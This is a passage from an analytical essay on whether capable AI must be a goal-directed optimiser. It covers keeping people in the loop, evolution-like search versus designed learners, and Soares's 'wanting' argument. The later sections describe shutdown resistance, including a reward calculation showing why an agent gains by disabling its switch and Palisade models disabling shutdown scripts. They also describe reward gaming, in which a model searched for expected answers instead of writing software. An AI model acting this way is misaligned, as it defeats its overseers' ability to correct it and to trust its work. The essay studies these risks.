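Flint's definition already allows for this division of labour, because it applies to the whole system. Flint connected this view with Eric Drexler's proposal to think of advanced AI as a comprehensive set of services rather than a single agent. In Flint's summary of the proposal, goal-directed agents are a tiny fraction of the intelligent systems people could build, and the most economically important AI systems at the time were not agents. For example, a shop could use one service to forecast demand, another to translate its catalogue and a third to plan deliveries, while a person decides what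 the shop is trying to achieve.

Shah expressed a similar hope in 2019, in the essay with the example of the car without sensors. He thought a person and an AI might together be goal-directed, as economic efficiency seems to require, even though the AI alone would not be. The person would supply the goals.

Whether a person can play this part depends on how quickly errors grow between checks. Suppose the process in the feedback equation takes one step a minute, with typical disturbances of 0.1, and a supervisor measures and corrects it perfectly once an hour. Just before each correction, the typical error will be 0.115 if a = 0.5, 0.77 if a = 1, and 66 if a = 1.1. An hourly check is more than enough for the first process and may be enough for the second, but it is useless for the third. So a manager can supervise a warehouse with hourly checks, but nobody can balance a walking robot that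 way. The robot needs its own fast controller, though that controller can be very simple and the person can still decide where the robot goes.

Kosoy objected to the services view in her review of Flint's essay. She argued that agency can arise in systems that nobody designed as agents, and that this is hard to avoid in a system powerful enough for "pivotal acts", meaning actions that decisively change the world. Her argument is a reason to be cautious about very ambitious uses of AI, but it doesn't show that a translation service has to become an agent.

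Services can also form an optimiser together. If software passes the demand forecast to an ordering program, and the ordering program sends instructions to delivery robots, the shop may stay stocked with no person involved. None of the services would do this alone, but together they would be a robust optimiser. Drexler's point about the parts is therefore compatible with Shah's premise about the whole, and dividing the work among services keeps people in control only if they remain part of the process.

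Even then, the AI's design matters. Shah warned about a system that repeatedly learns what people want and then acts on its latest estimate. The system may favour a plan to switch off further learning, because that would stop anyone from changing its goal. A person who gives it feedback does not necessarily supply the robustness, because the system may treat the feedback as a disturbance.

### When checking costs more than it saves

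The main economic argument against keeping people in the loop is that they are slow and expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues considered arrangements in which an expert lets a model try a job, checks the result, and does the job themselves if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the job takes the expert seven hours, checking takes one hour, and the check catches every failure. If the model gets one try, using it saves time only if it succeeds more than one time in seven.

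At a success rate of 50%, the expert spends an average of 4.5 hours per job. At 95%, this falls to 1.35 hours, about three-quarters of which is checking. Skipping the checks would save the business all 1.35 hours, but one job in 20 would go out wrong. This is worthwhile if a wrong job does less damage than 27 hours of the expert's time would cost, which may be true of an advertisement but not of the design of a bridge.

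As models improve, businesses face pressure to remove the person who checks the work, first where mistakes do little harm. The harm may also fall on someone other than whoever skipped the check. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, cites a survey in which 40% of 1,150 US workers said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month, which they or a colleague then had to redo. The senders had saved themselves the work of checking by leaving it to the recipients.

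Jones also reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects people and AI together to outperform either alone at first, but thinks using AIs alone will eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess. The comparison is reasonable for work with a clear result. It is weaker for work like managing a failing company, because a chess program always has exact information about the position, the legal moves and who has won, and the manager has nothing comparable.

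Events in 2026 are consistent with both sides. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in a single try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. Anyone can check a finished chart at a glance, so one would expect people to hand this task over early. Most of Epoch's other work still needs someone to find and fix the mistakes. Brand and Burnham expect the same in other digital professions, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

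The freelance market also suggests that many clients still want a person in charge. In *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, describes strong demand for "AI orchestrators" who combine technical skill with judgement, though she has an interest in saying so. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The extra hours could mean that people are doing the steering, or that they are building systems that will later work without them.

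Brown also said that clients' AI agents had begun posting jobs on Upwork to hire people for tasks the agents couldn't finish. In that arrangement, the AI pursues the goal and the person provides a bounded service. The agents had had little success by March 2026.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a more ambitious attempt from November. The newsletter's author asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues.

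Those issues are finished products, and the launch is the part of running a business that most resembles a GDPval task. To earn the money, the model would also have to keep subscribers, notice when its information was wrong and respond to competitors, with almost no human correction. A year of accounts from a business like this would be much better evidence that an AI can supply the robustness than another high score on one-shot tasks.

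Ability alone won't decide whether people stay in a job. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists other reasons they may remain essential: customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may require someone accountable, and the work may involve physical presence. A hospital could therefore keep a doctor in charge of a system that rarely needs correcting. The doctor would add robustness only if she could still recognise a mistake and had the time and authority to act on it.

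## How capable AI systems have been made, and what that leaves open about their aims

Even if most paid work needs a robust optimiser, people might write one by hand. In 2020, Shah predicted that they would find it easier to write an algorithm that finds one through search, and most of what developers have built since fits that prediction. There is still serious dispute about how much of the design people will leave to the search, and the answer affects how well anyone will understand the resulting AI.

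### The argument from data

Shah made a companion argument about deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning needs a lot of data, and a system that learned each job separately would have to relearn how the world works every time. Training on every possible task therefore can't reach human performance. Shah concluded that if deep learning does produce general AI, it must first produce a new optimising system, which will be the general AI.

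In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern illustrates the amount of data involved with a simple program that played roughly 200,000 games of Pong before it became slightly better than the game's built-in player. A shop manager who had to see 200,000 suppliers fail before learning what to do, at a rate of one a month, would need over 16,000 years.

Some methods learn from far fewer attempts. PILCO, which builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, whereas standard deep reinforcement learning can have difficulty doing this in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that nobody can run it on problems much harder than balancing the pole.

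Shah is right that training a separate network for each task is hopeless, but his conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. The shortage of data shows only that tasks must share knowledge. A single network can learn once how the world works and use that knowledge for many tasks. If engineers then adjust its weights slightly for each new task, the training algorithm is still doing the learning, and the network doesn't have to learn by itself.

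GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, provided evidence for the missing step. It could often do a new task after being given a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Training had produced this ability without anyone programming it, much as training produced a general procedure in the regression experiments.

### What people write and what they search for

People can leave more or less of the work to a search:

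| What people write | What the search finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Nothing | A stock rule |
| A learning algorithm | The behaviour | An image classifier |
| A search for learning algorithms | A learning algorithm, which then learns the behaviour | Evolution, if engineers could copy it |

Shah's premise is only that people won't write the behaviour of a general AI directly. They might still write its learning algorithm.

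Alan Turing made a similar forecast in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to simulate an adult's. His proposal mixed search with design. He compared changes to the child program with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection, but he hoped the process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

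In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known modern case for search, Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on people's knowledge of a subject. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. These examples are strong evidence against writing a system's behaviour by hand, but they don't show that people should stop writing learning algorithms, because people wrote the learning algorithms that succeeded.

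Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued for leaving the learning algorithm to a search as well. He thought most researchers were following a "manual" path, in which they discover the components of intelligence one by one for somebody to assemble later. He listed 58 possible components and called the list very partial. The ambitious projects he knew of had combined only about six to thirteen. Fifty-eight components form 1,653 pairs whose members might interfere with each other, not counting larger groups.

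Clune instead proposed automating the design of the network, its learning algorithm, and the environments it learns in. He thought the environments would be the hardest part. A system that plays Go against itself faces a steadily stronger opponent, but it won't learn to drive or write poetry by playing Go.

Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning. In computer vision, for example, researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then wrote only the detectors for edges and textures and let an algorithm learn how to combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let the algorithm learn the detectors too, and the results were better. Clune expected that the learning process itself would also come to be learned rather than designed by hand. He also pointed out that evolution had already produced general intelligence from a very simple process, so the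 approach can work.

Evolution shows that the approach is possible, but it used an amount of computation that Clune himself called unfathomable. The history of vision is also weaker support than it looks, because people designed the learning algorithms that replaced the hand-made detectors. People also designed the transformer, on which most later language models have been based. Clune thought the automated path would probably reach general AI first, but that either path might.

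### Slow selection and fast learning

A search over whole learners gets very little information from each trial. Gwern compares it to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which gives the owner one bit of information about millions of decisions. Evolution still works because it tries a huge number of variants and keeps the survivors.

The remedy is to let the slow process select a faster one. DeepMind did this with agents that played capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned from frequent internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An outer process compared 30 agents by whether they won, and replaced weak ones with copies of stronger ones, changing the copies' internal rewards and other settings. Finding the best of 30 agents supplies at most 4.9 bits of information, so the outer process could not have taught them to play. It only had to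 correct the inner learning when the internal rewards stopped leading to wins.

Gwern explains why a search might produce a learner, and why that learner's aims might differ from those the search selects for. An agent that has learned to collect points may keep collecting them in a match where points don't help its team. The search can correct this only if such matches occur and it has time to act on the results.

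The comparison with evolution can also exaggerate how fast the inner learner will improve. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) disputes the expectation that AI training will repeat what happened to humans, whose culture advanced far faster than their genes. He argues that for this to happen, developers would have to build an obvious inner optimiser, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. Ordinary training isn't like this, because it adjusts the network throughout. But a commenter suggested that the comparison has become somewhat better since models began to reason at length in text, because that reasoning is a process of improvement inside the trained system.

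### The case for writing the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case against Clune's path in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He considered a scenario in which people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm then works as a general AI without the outer one. He thought any two of these features might well occur together, but not all three.

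His main reason is that a search is best at designing programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier is a good example, since it can run thousands of times a second and needs a great deal of detail about how things look. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer but works by a few fairly simple principles.

Suppose each trial of a learning algorithm takes a month, and the outer search compares 32 versions at a time and keeps the best. The search gains five bits of information a month, or 1,200 bits after 20 years, which is about two lines of program text. That may be enough to adjust some settings, but not to design a mind. An outer search can gain more if it calculates how each setting affected the result, though this becomes harder as the trials get longer.

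A reader objected that researchers had already used an evolutionary search to rediscover temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that, by his calculation, the search had supplied at most 104 bits, or 13 bytes. People had written thousands of lines of code around those bytes and had made sure that the search could express the methods they already knew. There were still about 2 × 10³¹ candidates, so the search made a real contribution, but only within a space that people had designed.

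Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to a programmer's code, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses, so almost all of a person's knowledge must come from learning. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution by writing the learner's code.

He also doubted that training would produce a system that both starts with a lot of knowledge and can keep adding to it indefinitely. If a model already knows what is in a biology textbook, a biology test doesn't reward it for learning from the book. This problem seems less serious than he suggests, because training on ordinary text rewards both knowledge and learning. A model may know a great deal about families and still have to work out who is whose sister in a novel it has never seen.

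Byrnes's remaining argument is that trained networks can be slow. If a network needs to store and retrieve data, it may have to imitate a computer's memory by multiplying matrices, which is far slower than using the memory chip. He expected such slowdowns to reach several orders of magnitude. A commenter thought that a network designed to suit its hardware could run almost any useful algorithm with less than a tenfold slowdown. AI agents can also now avoid much of the problem by writing and running code, such as a short program to sort a long list.

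### Learning after training

In the discussion, Shah identified a more precise disagreement, over whether a reasonably efficient general AI could work without changing its own weights after training. Shah thought it could, perhaps by keeping new knowledge in an external memory while its developers retrained it every few days or less often.

Byrnes thought this would limit what the system could do. Someone who learns to repair bicycles picks up thousands of linked facts, such as what a loose chain looks like and how it feels to the rider. The brain organises these facts so that the right one comes to mind when needed. A long list of notes contains the same information, but it gets harder to search as it grows.

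Agents in 2026 mostly work as Shah described. They keep notes, read files and use long inputs, while their weights stay fixed until the next training run. On METR's tasks, the best agents can often finish work that takes a person 16 hours. This supports Shah's view for jobs of about that length. A year in a new profession would be a better test of Byrnes's argument, because the agent would have to build ideas on others it had learned on the job.

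In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes still expected the most powerful AI to come from a "brain-like" approach rather than from larger language models. He estimated that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagreed with him.

His forecast would not necessarily refute Shah's premise. Engineers might write a learning algorithm and let it read and practise until it can do most jobs. If the untrained program already counts as a general AI, then people wrote it directly, but if only the trained system counts, an algorithm found most of what makes it general. Shah defines a general AI by the tasks it can solve, and the untrained program can't solve any yet, so counting only the trained system fits his definition better. Still, the engineers would understand how the system learns, which they might not if a search had designed the learning algorithm.

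### Planners that people write

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi in 2017, divides the work between a tree search written by people and a trained network. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses this output to examine possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search selected. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats.

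AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game. Its successor, MuZero, learned a model of the game instead, though people still wrote the search that uses it. The model predicts only what the search needs, such as rewards, good moves and the likely winner, so it doesn't have to predict what the board will look like.

Yann LeCun proposed extending this approach to general intelligence in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, one part proposes a sequence of actions, a learned world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores those results. The system looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. For familiar tasks, it can train a fast policy to imitate its plans, so it doesn't have to plan every time.

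These systems are robust optimisers in Flint's sense, and they search internally. But they aren't learned optimisers as *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines them, because people wrote the search. That could make them safer, since developers would know where the objective is and could change it. If general AI were made this way, Shah's premise about engineers would be only partly right, because a search would find the knowledge but people would write the part that steers the system.

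A system may not pursue what people want even if we know where its objective is. LeCun's cost module includes a learned part that predicts future costs, and its predictions can be wrong. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is bad but gets an excellent rating from the system. A planner that evaluates only one plan will rarely choose a plan like this. If it evaluates 10,000, about ten will be bad plans with excellent ratings, and it will probably choose one of them unless a good plan is rated even higher. A stronger search is therefore more likely to choose a plan that the system has misjudged.

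### What developers do now

Leading language models don't fit any of these proposals exactly. Developers write the architecture and the learning algorithm. They then pretrain the model to predict a vast amount of text, which gives it general knowledge and some ability to learn from examples in its input. After that, they train it with reinforcement learning and add ordinary software that lets it use tools and keep working.

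Nobody wrote the model's knowledge or its strategies for solving problems, which fits Shah's premise better than it fits a plan to write the AI by hand. People did design the learning algorithm, which is closer to Byrnes's picture than to Clune's. Byrnes argued in 2021 that reasoning needs no special outer search, since reinforcement learning can teach a chain of reasoning in the same way as a series of actions. Developers have since trained models to reason in much this way, but they used language models, which Byrnes doesn't expect to lead to the most powerful AI.

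Machines can now discover useful learning rules too. Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an example in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained a population of agents in many environments. A separate network used each agent's experience to set the targets for updating that agent's policy and predictions. The researchers adjusted this network so that the agents trained with it would earn more reward. The resulting rule outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games, and beat several leading ones on tests not used to discover it.

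This is better evidence for Clune's forecast than the 104-bit formula was. The discovered rule is a neural network, so nobody can simply write it down and explain it. But people chose the general form of the agents, the environments and the method of gradient descent. Published methods for training language models still rely mostly on rules that people wrote. The evidence would be much stronger if developers used a discovered rule to train a leading general-purpose model.

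### What "easier for humans" means when AI writes the code

Shah's premise compares the human effort that two approaches require. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, which makes both approaches easier. Suppose that writing a general AI by hand would cost 1,000 units, all for programming, while the search-based approach would cost 50 for programming and 50 for computing power. Search would be ten times cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of programming by 95% and computing power costs the same as before, writing the AI by hand costs 50 and search costs 52.5, so search is no longer cheaper.

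That calculation assumes that somebody knows what code to write. People usually train image classifiers because nobody can say in detail what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and writing code faster doesn't help with that. Cheaper code would help much more with Byrnes's or LeCun's plans, in which people have to design and connect a limited number of parts.

AI systems could also design new learning algorithms, test them and keep the best. This is a search, but an AI that understands why a version failed can propose a sensible change instead of a random one, as Turing's experimenter would. That makes it a third possibility besides the two Byrnes contrasts, human design and blind search. The resulting code might be readable even though no person had read it. For safety, whether anyone understood the learning algorithm would matter more than who wrote it.

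AI systems don't yet do this work alone. The OpenAI and METR results on research work suggest that developers have handed over much more of the programming than of the judgement about what is worth trying. For now, people choose the approach, so what is easier for humans still matters. If AI systems take over that choice too, Shah's premise will have to be about what is easier for AI systems, and the history of human engineering will be a poor guide to that.

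### What a search selects for

None of this determines what the resulting AI will aim at. In Flint's terms, an agent and its environment together determine which states the system tends towards. A commenter on Shah's argument pointed out that people who try many agents and hope for the best may therefore get a system that tends towards states they didn't want, which is misalignment. Alignment would mean specifying the environment and the desired states first, then working out which agent would lead to those states in that environment. Training does only part of this, because an agent's score depends only on what it does in its training environments.

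Suppose developers train two delivery robots in a town where every customer has a blue door. One learns to read the address on the parcel, and the other learns to look for the nearest unvisited blue door along its route. If the routes always visit the addresses in order, both robots make every delivery correctly and get the same training score. They would behave differently if someone painted a door red, because the second robot would no longer stop there.

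Shah defined an aligned AI as one that, combined with its user, forms an optimising system for doing what the user wants. Flint suggested a similar test, in which adding an aligned AI leaves a person's target unchanged but the two together reach it faster or more reliably. Both definitions concern only behaviour. Shah admitted that they can't express whether an AI is *trying* to help, and counted this as a weakness of the framework.

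He also thought that people might be able to redirect a general AI with instructions, and language models largely support this view. The same model will write a program, look for faults in it or delete it, depending on the request. But an instruction changes only part of what a model aims at. Developers also train models to be helpful, to refuse some requests and to score well on tests, and those tendencies remain when the request changes.

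### Does steering past obstacles amount to wanting?

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system able to complete long projects must keep returning to its target after each setback, because plans keep running into obstacles. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about feelings. For example, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He was responding to the many people who were reassured that the language models of 2023 didn't seem to want anything. Those models were also bad at long projects, and Soares argued that both facts had the same explanation.

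This is very close to Flint's definition of an optimising system. If Shah is right that useful work needs robust optimisers, wanting in this sense follows almost immediately, and Soares says the point seems nearly a tautology. His further claims are the ones that matter for safety. He argues that the AI's target need not be the one it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but they came to desire food, warmth and friendship, and later invented contraception. He also argues that a system good at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. Soares admits that he offers even less argument for the claim about targets than for the rest.

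The best reply in the discussion was that a system can be good at working out how to achieve a goal without having that goal itself. Someone can ask it which action would best achieve X, and then ask the same question about Y. If it "wants" whatever the latest request specifies, people can control what it wants by changing the request. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to do this. According to this reply, Soares's side used a weak meaning of "want" to show that capable systems have wants, and then a strong one to show that they are dangerous.

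Defenders of Soares answered that nobody can get a complete plan from such a system in advance. If a research project involves 20 experiments with two possible results each, a full plan has to cover over a million sequences of results, while a researcher who reacts as they come in only has to deal with 20 results. They concluded that the AI has to keep steering the project. But as another commenter pointed out, people can ask it again after every experiment. The people and the model together then steer towards the goal over months, while the model only answers one question at a time.

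That commenter also described how such a system might be trained. A person reviews each hour of the AI's work on a six-month project and rates how promising it seems. The AI is then more likely to aim for actions that look good to the rater than for any outcome six months away. This may be safer, but it may also perform worse because a rater can miss the value of an unusual step.

A later reviewer of the essay, probably Byrnes, listed three ways an AI might be good at long projects without becoming dangerous. The AI might also have a desire to act with integrity that outweighs its other goal when the two conflict. Its training might give it a goal in a form that doesn't make betrayal attractive in new situations. Or people might decide not to build systems that pursue long projects on their own. The reviewer called Soares's main point important but obvious, and thought nothing in the essay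 showed that disaster was likely.

These replies seem right that the ability to recover from setbacks doesn't imply a fixed or hidden goal. But some relied on how language models worked in 2023, when most of a model's ability came from imitating human text and people wrote the software that turned it into an agent. One critic said the reassurance would fail if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the system's power came from it. Developers have moved in that direction since late 2024.

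*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) gives some support to the link between ability and persistence. It tested models on simple tasks designed to measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so many pairs of tests would be highly correlated. The result also concerns what models can do when given a task, and provides little evidence about whether they have goals of their own.

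The critics predicted that a system that earns high reward in many different situations will probably come to aim for reward, or for something that usually goes with it. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol fits this prediction well, since the model looked for the expected answers instead of writing the software its developers wanted. It also fits Soares's claim that a system's target may not be the one its developers intended. The two sides disagree less about such cases than about whether the same tendency would lead a more capable system to resist its developers.

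### Switching it off

Shah warned that robustness would "possibly" extend to attempts to turn a system off. The qualification matters because robustness to one disturbance doesn't imply robustness to another. A factory robot can hold its arm steady under a heavy load and still stop when someone presses the emergency button. A thermostat copes with changes in the weather but does nothing to prevent someone from unplugging it. To resist being switched off, a system must be able to recognise the attempt and act against it, and stopping must take it further from its target.

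Training can give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task, finishes 90% of the time if left alone, and is switched off early in 20% of attempts. An agent that allows the shutdowns averages 0.72, while one that disables the switch averages 0.9. If developers subtract 1 whenever they catch an agent disabling the switch, they have to catch it more than 18% of the time for resisting to earn less than allowing shutdown. Developers can also change the target, for example by giving full reward to an agent that stops when asked. But the agent might then try to get itself switched off whenever the task is difficult, so developers have to set the reward for stopping carefully.

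Most training tasks probably don't include anyone trying to switch the agent off. If someone later tries to, the agent's response depends on how it generalises from the obstacles it met in training. Soares expects it to treat the person as another obstacle. But it could equally have learned that people's instructions define its task, in which case an instruction to stop would replace the old target.

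Experiments so far suggest that both can happen. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sometimes disabled the shutdown script. They generally did so less often when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, which suggests that part of the problem was how they understood the task. But a few still sometimes disabled the script despite that instruction.
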